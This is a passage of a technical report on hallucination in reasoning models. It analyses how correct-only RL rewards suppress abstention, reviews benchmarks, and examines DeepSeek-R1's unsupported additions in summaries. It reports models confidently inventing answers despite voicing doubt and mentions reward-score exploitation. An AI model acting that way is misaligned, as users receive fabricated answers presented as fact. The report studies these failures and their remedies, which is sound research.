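Each prompt in the transcript depends only on the question, the earlier replies and chance. Each reply depends only on the prompt, the model and chance. The correct answer can therefore affect the transcript only through the effect it had on the model during training, which gives a chain:

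A → p̂ → T → R̂

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that information about A cannot increase along such a chain:

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

Fano's inequality turns this limit into an error rate. Let P_e be the probability that R̂ differs from A. Someone who has seen R̂ and wants to know A still has to learn whether R̂ is right, which is worth at most log 2, or one bit. If R̂ is wrong, they also have to learn which candidate is right, which is worth at most log m. The uncertainty that remains is therefore at most log 2 + P_e · log m. It was log m to begin with, so R̂ must have supplied at least log m − log 2 − P_e · log m. Since R̂ cannot supply more than the model contains:

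P_e ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, the mutual information is zero. There are 365 possible dates and log₂ 365 is 8.51 bits, so P_e is at least 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%. A blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. The bound is lower because the derivation allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the answer is right. A blind guess is almost certainly wrong, so that uncertainty is only about 0.03 bits, and using this value raises the bound to about 99.7%.

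Partial information makes the bound much looser. A model with only the month would have about 3.6 bits of information about the date. The formula would then guarantee an error rate of at least 46%, but the model's best guess would be wrong about 97% of the time. The theorem is most useful for facts about which the model has almost no information.

P_e also counts "I don't know" as an error, because it is not the correct answer. A model that declined every question would have a P_e of 100% and would never hallucinate. Zhao and colleagues therefore restate the result for wrong answers alone:

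hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

For the unknown birthday, the last term is about 12%. A model that always answers must therefore hallucinate at least 88% of the time, and one that answers half the time must hallucinate at least 38% of the time. If the model answers only one time in ten, the bound falls below zero and no longer implies any hallucination. The theorem helps explain why accuracy stops rising, but it does not predict that longer reasoning will make a model answer more often. Zhao and colleagues observed that effect but leave its cause open. Training that rewards guessing is one possible cause.

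### When the missing fact is within reach

The theorem sets an upper limit but does not show how close a model comes to it. Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has the information it needs but has not yet made full use of it, and information-limited if the information is missing or very weak. The Pink Floyd question is compute-limited for a model that has learned when Picasso died and when the albums came out. The question about the unknown birthday remains information-limited however long the model reasons.

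In a test of GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, more reasoning helped only when the model had a search tool. The questions require combining obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article, and identifies the article's author only as sharing a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With search, raising the reasoning effort increased accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest effort as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its error rate rose by over 10 percentage points.

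The search results give the model information about the answer that training did not, so what it learned in training no longer limits its accuracy. But a model that works for longer with a search tool can also run more searches, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more searching from that of more reasoning. Some of the gain presumably comes from finding more evidence and some from using it better.

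Medical questions often need both recall and reasoning, and more reasoning effort can improve the answers there too. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium. The models also used more tokens on the questions they got wrong, but hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that the length caused the mistakes.

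### Other tests from 2026

Jung and Gonen (2026) report a result that directly conflicts with the rise in errors that Zhao and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. In *PhantomBench*, they asked models about more than 60,000 plausible terms and names that do not exist, such as "pericline circuit", and counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. When they raised gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort, its hallucination rate fell from 55% to 41% on questions about what the invented terms mean, from 55% to 31% on when they originated and from 73% to 44% on where they originated.

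The prompts may explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues invited the model to say "I don't know", and at low effort it often did, so there were many declined questions that it could answer wrongly at higher effort. The sample questions in *PhantomBench* contain no such invitation, so the model had a high error rate at low effort and more room to improve. Jung and Gonen also counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often hit its token limit first. If the unfinished replies were more likely to have ended in an invented answer, excluding them would make medium effort look better than it was.

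*HalluWorld* (2026), which asks about an artificial grid world where the researchers know every fact, found that reasoning had hardly any effect on hallucination in two models. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because it did worse on questions about causes. HalluHard also found no consistent gain from more effort, although turning reasoning on did help in that test.

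A model can also express doubt while reasoning and still make up an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asks questions about videos, including some questions that have no answer. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at abstaining on the unanswerable ones, by 4 to 13 points depending on the data. But in 24% of the examined cases where a Qwen reasoning model made something up, it expressed doubt and gave the invented answer anyway.

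Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than increasing reasoning effort. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of software bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest of four settings, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt made a larger difference, which suggests that the model needed to be told that doing nothing was acceptable.

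## How rewards for correct answers teach a model to guess

Most reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes an outcome reward plus an extra score for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

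Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, so a model that maximises its reward never abstains.

### One group of sixteen attempts

DeepSeek trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the attempts with each other. If there are G attempts and attempt i earns a reward of r_i, its advantage is:

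A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average, over all the attempts, of

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL

Here ρ_i is the probability the updated model gives attempt i, divided by the probability given by the model that generated it. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits each update by keeping ρ_i close to 1, and the KL term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

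DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. Suppose 4 are correct, 8 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know", and all 16 use the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

| Reply | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | +1.73 | +6.93 |
| Wrong | 8 | 0 | −0.58 | −4.62 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −2.31 |

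Training discourages an honest abstention exactly as much as a false answer. The model still becomes more willing to answer in general, because rewarding correct answers also reinforces giving an answer at all. The 12 attempts that give an answer, right or wrong, have an average advantage of +0.19, compared with −0.58 for the abstentions.

The same thing happens whenever a group contains at least one correct answer and one abstention, so the model learns not to abstain on questions it sometimes gets right. If no attempt is correct, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. It therefore never learns to abstain on questions it always gets wrong.

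In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with this reward on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. In the training run they plotted, the model stopped abstaining early on, while its accuracy kept rising. The table shows the results on other questions from the same collection.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.7% → 56.3% | 55.3% → 43.7% | 6.0% → 0% |
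| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.0% → 37.0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 32.5% → 0% |

Once a model stops declining questions, it hallucinates on every question it does not get right, so both models ended with a failure-to-abstain rate of 100%. The error rate rises if the model used to decline more questions than it has since learned to answer correctly. Llama had declined only 6.0% of the questions and learned to answer another 17.6% correctly, so it made fewer errors. Qwen made many more, because it had declined 32.5% and learned to answer only another 14.0%.

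*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the same two models on four sets of factual questions. When the models answered from memory, training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct raised the average error rate from 61% to 71% for Qwen and from 53% to 63% for Llama. When the models could read retrieved documents, Llama's error rate fell from 54% to 48%, because its accuracy rose by over 14 points, which was more than the share of questions it had declined before training (about 8%).

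### Twelve models and three theorems

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) paired six ordinary models with six reasoning models and tested them on TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a Chinese test) and HaluEval, in which the model picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests.

Only two of the pairs test reinforcement learning directly: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The other four reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating text that R1 wrote. The table shows the share of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested later in the paper.

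| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

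OpenAI also trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning, yet o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain the lowest scores on HaluEval, since picking one of the two answers at random would give about 50% and one model scored 11.6%. That model may, for example, have given replies in a form that the grader could not match to either answer.

Li and Ng then read R1's replies to 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of the errors came from a wrong step in the reasoning. Li and Ng suspect that the outcome reward is responsible, since it does not depend on the intermediate steps. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a chain of thought includes a false claim but still reaches the correct answer, training makes the false claim more likely too.

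They also offer three theorems on why an outcome reward leads to hallucination. One concerns the gradient, the direction in which a sampled answer pushes the model's parameters. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the gradient is about

p(1 − p) · ‖∇ log π(y*)‖²

where the last factor is the squared size of the push from a correct answer y*. Li and Ng say that this variance is extremely high when p is small. For a push of a given size, the opposite is true: p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.0099 when p is 1%. What grows is the variance relative to the squared mean, which is (1 − p)/p, or 1 in the first case and 99 in the second. Training on hard questions is therefore slow and noisy. With p at 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer at all. But slow learning leaves the model roughly as it was, and does not explain why it would hallucinate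 more than before.

Another theorem concerns entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over answers. To find correct answers that it rarely gives, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, and Li and Ng argue that this randomness increases hallucination. Their proof assumes that training keeps the randomness high, but measurements suggest that it falls. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training on mathematics raised a Qwen3 model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and also increased its overconfidence.

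The remaining theorem states that a model can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer to a question. It never samples a correct answer, so it never earns a reward and the gradient is zero. The theorem is correct, and it explains how an error can persist through training. But a model that always says "I don't know" is stuck in the same way, so the theorem doesn't explain why training would replace abstentions with false answers.

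The theorems classify answers only as correct or not, with no separate category for abstention, so they leave out the effect that the group of 16 attempts shows. Gao and colleagues did find a model stuck in the way the last theorem describes, but what it had lost was the ability to abstain. After a first stage of training with only the correct-or-not reward, a second stage that rewarded abstention had no effect, because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

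Li and Ng's remedy scores the reasoning as well as the answer. It splits the chain of thought into sentences and uses Vectara's HHEM to compare each with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The method also reverses the advantage for individual sentences where necessary, so that training discourages a false sentence in a successful attempt and encourages a true one in a failed attempt.

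They trained three small models this way on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Any training on the same questions would have produced part of these gains, so ordinary GRPO on the same data is a fairer comparison. The new method outscored it on both HaluEval and MATH-500.

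This reward penalizes false reasoning but still gives no credit for abstaining. A wrong answer scores 1 if the passages support every sentence that led to it. An abstention scores 0 if the passages neither support nor contradict the reasoning before it.

### Questions that have no answer

A question with no answer is a cleaner test of abstention, since any definite answer is unfounded. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward because all the problems had answers.

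After training, the models refused far fewer unanswerable questions. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the rates of the other three models ended at 0% or 1%. Shi and colleagues used PPO, so the effect does not depend on GRPO's way of comparing attempts.

One of their examples is a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. When that detail is removed, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

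To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by removing a key detail or making it vague. The table compares standard training with the modified training for two of the models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
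| Unanswerable competition problems, refused | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| Olympiad problems, solved | 25% → 23% | 11% → 9% |
| AMC 2023 competition, solved | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed at 10% and needed 30% of the problems to be unanswerable before it refused reliably.

The results on factual questions do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's versions of the training problems, about 13% failed, so the reward sometimes encouraged the model to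 refuse a problem it could have solved.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of question. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should not give a definite answer to, because a detail is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

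Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One was s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to reason, and the other was a Llama model distilled from R1. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects for which developers train such models. Both models learned from written examples of reasoning, so neither is direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

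The more direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the model learned from example answers and human preferences. It then got worse in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers.

The reasoning models often detected the problem, and their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate when it is not. The models in AbstentionBench abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to do so, which also suggests that the failure comes partly from what the models have learned to report.

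### When reinforcement learning helps

Reinforcement learning does not have to increase hallucination. It reduces errors if it teaches a model to answer more questions than the model used to decline, or if a confident false answer earns a lower reward than admitting doubt.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Reasoning* that a simple outcome reward can make models more accurate on factual questions. They trained three models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters to answer without any chain of thought, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5. Across models and tests, the average relative gain was about 27%.

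The models had not learned new facts. Before training, they often gave the correct answer only once in many attempts, and training made it their most likely answer. One or two attempts after training were about as successful as 16 to 32 attempts before it, but with 256 attempts the difference nearly disappeared. Training did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely given a correct answer before training. Yang and colleagues did not measure abstention, so their results show the benefit of an outcome reward but not the harm it does by discouraging abstention. That harm is likely to be greatest on tests like SimpleQA, where the models have little knowledge to recover.

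Reasoning models can also be better at judging their own answers when asked. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts for answers and the probability that each answer was correct. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 4.2 percentage points for a Qwen model distilled from R1 and 12.9 points for the ordinary Qwen model, although their accuracy was almost the same. The published figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places on every test. That looks like a copying error, so the count of 33 may be wrong, but the other models show the same trend.

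This is compatible with the drop in abstention, because Yoon and colleagues required every model to answer and state its confidence, whereas AbstentionBench allows models to decline. Calibration improved as the chain of thought went on, so reasoning seems to give the model useful evidence about whether its answer is right. But a reward for correct answers alone does not train the model to use that evidence to decline.

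The training algorithm affects confidence too. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, while PPO did not. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO solved the problem, but GRPO would still penalize abstentions as much as wrong answers. In the group of 16 attempts, both would have an advantage of −0.25, while correct answers would have +0.75.

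To protect it, the reward itself has to change. A method called RLCR has the model state its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward as

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model says it is 90% sure and −0.01 if it says it is 10% sure. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the model earns the most on average by stating exactly p, and that average is p². The model therefore benefits both from finding a more likely answer and from reporting its confidence honestly. It still has no reason to decline, since an answer with even a small chance of being right earns more than 0 on average, but the user can see how unsure it is.

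Other training methods penalise wrong answers or reward abstention directly. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a reasoning model for saying "I don't know" when none of its sampled chains of thought reaches a correct answer. In that case, the model learns nothing from a plain outcome reward. On mathematics and common-sense questions, this method reduced the paper's estimate of hallucination by 58–72%, and the models still answered 86–91% of the questions.

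## DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that still hallucinates

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and made its parameters free to download. Like DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that the company had released a month earlier, R1 comes from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The two models are therefore the same size and learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in how much they hallucinate has to come from post-training or from the reasoning that R1 does before it answers.

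R1 is much better than V3 at mathematics. It solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, while V3 solved 39.2%. R1's record on hallucination is mixed. It answers more factual questions correctly than V3, but in one test its summaries contained unsupported statements almost four times as often as V3's.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek first trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning on problems from mathematics, programming and logic, without giving it worked examples of reasoning. The training used the outcome reward described earlier. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of thought, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

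Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the longer process that produced R1 itself. It had three intermediate models:

- **Dev1:** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
- **Dev2:** Dev1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
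- **Dev3:** DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from Dev2 and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection.
- **R1:** Dev3 went through a final round of reinforcement learning, which added general requests to the reasoning problems. Separate models scored the replies to these requests for helpfulness and safety.

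The table shows the percentage scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 20.1 | – | – | 58.6 |
| V3 | 24.9 | 68.0 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| R1-Zero | 30.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | 17.8 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | 28.2 | 64.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | 24.9 | 66.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
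| R1 | 30.1 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

Every round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on SimpleQA, by 10.2 points from V3-Base to R1-Zero, 10.4 from Dev1 to Dev2 and 5.2 from Dev3 to R1. R1-Zero's training problems are unlikely to have taught it the facts that SimpleQA tests, such as who won an award, so it probably got better at recalling facts that V3-Base had already stored. That fits the evidence from Gekhman, Calderon and their colleagues that reasoning can help a model recall stored facts. Some of the gain may have other causes. V3-Base was never trained to answer questions in a set format, so its score may understate how many facts it has stored. A model that starts answering questions it used to decline also gets a few more right by luck.

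Fine-tuning the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of reasoning produced Dev1 and lowered the score to 17.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weaker mathematics to the small size of that dataset, which may also explain its weaker recall of facts.

### The other 70% of the questions

R1 answered 30.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and V3 answered 24.9%. DeepSeek's table reports only these shares, so it does not show how many of the remaining replies were false and how many were abstentions.

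The missing figures could reverse the comparison. If R1 answered every question and V3 declined 20% of them, R1's error rate would be 69.9% and V3's 55.1%, so the more accurate model would also hallucinate more. If instead R1 declined 20% and V3 none, R1's error rate would be 49.9% and V3's 75.1%. The published scores fit both cases.

On Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, R1 scored lower than V3. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this mainly to safety training, which made R1 refuse certain questions, and says R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

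The scores by stage support part of this. The safety training took place in the final round of reinforcement learning, when the Chinese score fell by 3.2 points while the English score rose by 5.2. If the Chinese score had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 72.1%. No published stage reached 70%. Refusals may well explain the final drop, but they do not explain why R1-Zero and Dev2, which had not yet gone through that round, also scored below V3.

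If DeepSeek is right, R1's lower accuracy in Chinese comes partly from refusals, which are not hallucinations. A refusal also differs from saying "I don't know", because a model can refuse a sensitive question that it could answer correctly.

### Summaries under two kinds of grader

Vectara's leaderboard instead tests whether a model can summarise an article without adding anything to it. Soon after R1's release, Vectara ran R1 and V3 on the articles it was then using. It graded the summaries with its own model, HHEM, and with other graders that followed the method of Google's FACTS Grounding test and combined the verdicts of two general-purpose language models. Vectara also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o. The table gives the hallucination rates.

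| Grader | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99% | 4.37% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99% | 3.09% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69% | 3.89% | 1.89% | 1.39% |

R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 with every grader, but the size of the difference varied widely. R1's rate was 3.7 times V3's with HHEM and about 1.5 times with the others. For OpenAI's models, even which one hallucinates more depends on the grader. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

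The rates from the FACTS-style graders mostly differ by multiples of about 0.1 points, which suggests a test set of around 1,000 articles. On that assumption, these graders rejected 11 to 14 more summaries from R1 than from V3, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. HHEM rejected about 104 more, far too many to be explained by chance.

R1's median HHEM score was 0.91, close to V3's 0.93. The means were further apart, at 0.82 and 0.92, because a minority of R1's summaries scored much lower than the rest. Vectara suspected that many of these were borderline cases, since the standard deviation of R1's scores was 0.23, compared with 0.06 for V3.

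The standard deviation given for V3 cannot be right if Vectara used its usual cut-off of 0.5. With 3.9% of the summaries below 0.5 and a mean of 0.92, it has to be at least 0.08, even if all the other summaries have identical scores. The difference in spread is therefore weak evidence for borderline cases, and having people read R1's summaries was a better way to find out what was wrong with them.

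### What R1 adds

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives examples of R1 adding details that were not in the articles it summarized. One article says little more than that a comedian and a rapper host the show *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the article. Another article describes plants that police found in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis.

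Vectara calls additions like these benign, meaning that the article does not support them but general knowledge or logic does, and a reader would probably accept them. Under this report's definitions, they are faithfulness hallucinations but not factual ones. They do little harm in a news digest but matter more when the reader needs to know exactly what a document states, as with a contract or witness statement.

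To check HHEM's results, Vectara had five people annotate 50 pairs of summaries, each with one by R1 and one by V3 of the same article.

| Model | Hallucinated | Harmless additions only | Not harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from harmless additions. Vectara concludes that R1 "overhelps", adding information that it was told to leave out.

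These counts are not hallucination rates, because Vectara drew the pairs at random only from articles for which HHEM had flagged exactly one of the two summaries. Given HHEM's overall rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3, such articles make up between 10% and 18% of the test set, and R1 wrote the flagged summary in roughly four-fifths of them or more. This selection made a high count for R1 almost certain. It also left out every article for which HHEM passed both summaries, where the annotators might have found further errors by either model, so the near tie of 13 to 12 does not establish that R1 and V3 make serious errors equally often.

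The annotations also show that HHEM missed most of V3's hallucinated summaries. It agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Since HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair, these percentages fit the annotators' counts only if it missed 12 to 15 of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries. By the annotators' standard, V3's official rate of 3.9% is probably too low, and the fourfold difference between the models may be overstated.

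Language models acting as judges did worse on R1's summaries. With the FACTS prompt, they agreed with the annotators on only 17% of the summaries. A judge that ignored every harmless addition but got everything else right would have agreed on 34% (17 of 50), so these judges must have missed some serious errors too. When Vectara prompted them to check each sentence separately, their agreement rose to 78% on R1's summaries but fell from 67% to 62% on V3's.

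Vectara presents these results as a reason to prefer HHEM, but it sells hallucination detection and so has an interest in that conclusion. The sample also favors its product. A grader that flagged all 50 of R1's summaries without reading them would have agreed with the annotators 92% of the time, more often than HHEM did.

### Whether the reasoning is to blame

The increase in hallucination rate from ordinary to reasoning models varied across the other pairs in Vectara's figures. By HHEM, the rate rose from 1.3% for an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1.8% for a reasoning version, and from 3.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to 16.1% for its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

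Vectara then ran a more direct test, inserting R1's chain of thought about each article into V3's prompt and telling V3 to use it to write a summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.9% without R1's reasoning, a difference of perhaps six articles. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

Evidently, reading R1's reasoning is not enough by itself to make a model hallucinate. But the experiment gave V3 only the text of that reasoning, and V3 still wrote the summaries. The training that taught R1 to reason may also have changed how it writes its final answers. To test that, R1 would have to write summaries without its chain of thought, or with V3's instead.

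Poor reading is an unlikely cause. On FRAMES, which DeepSeek describes as a test of analysing long documents, R1 scored 82.5% and V3 73.3%. R1 also seems no more likely than V3 to ignore a supplied text in favour of its own knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave both models 100 questions, each with a passage containing a false answer. Both followed the passage 78% of the time. When the passage was irrelevant, R1 replied that it did not know in 94% of cases and V3 in 93%.

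R1 may be worse at following the instruction to use only the article. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness to a document partly measure how well a model obeys such instructions, as well as its tendency to hallucinate. R1 scored 2.8 points lower than V3 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction-following. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a Beijing research institute, compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on newly written instructions. The reasoning version followed single instructions less well only for Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek series. Both tests use instructions that a program can check, such as rules about format, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

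The last round of training is another possible cause. DeepSeek scored replies for helpfulness using a model trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, with V3 judging which reply in each pair was better. If V3 preferred replies with useful background, the training would have encouraged additions such as "South Korean". DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected replies similar in length, which would discourage padding but not an extra adjective. It also used the helpfulness score only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using it for longer could lead R1 to exploit the score.

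This explanation is speculative, but researchers could check it by running Vectara's test on R1-Zero, which never went through that round and is free to download. The test could show whether R1-Zero adds less to its summaries than R1 does. Researchers would have to interpret the result carefully, because R1-Zero often fails to follow instructions (it scored 46.6% on IF-Eval).

### Other models trained in similar ways

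The models distilled from R1 do not share its advantage on factual questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped reasoning models by training method and tested each one against an ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. No model had access to documents. The table shows accuracy for six of the 12 pairs.

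| Training of the reasoning model | Ordinary model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
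| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation from R1 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that had gone through both kinds of training gained accuracy on both tests. Each of the other eight lost accuracy on at least one test and on average across the two. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of training reduces hallucination, while either alone increases it.

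DeepSeek's own SimpleQA scores only partly fit that rule. Dev2 and R1, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored above V3-Base, and Dev1, which had only fine-tuning, scored below it. But R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, scored the highest of any stage, and Dev3, which had only fine-tuning, scored 4.8 points above V3-Base.

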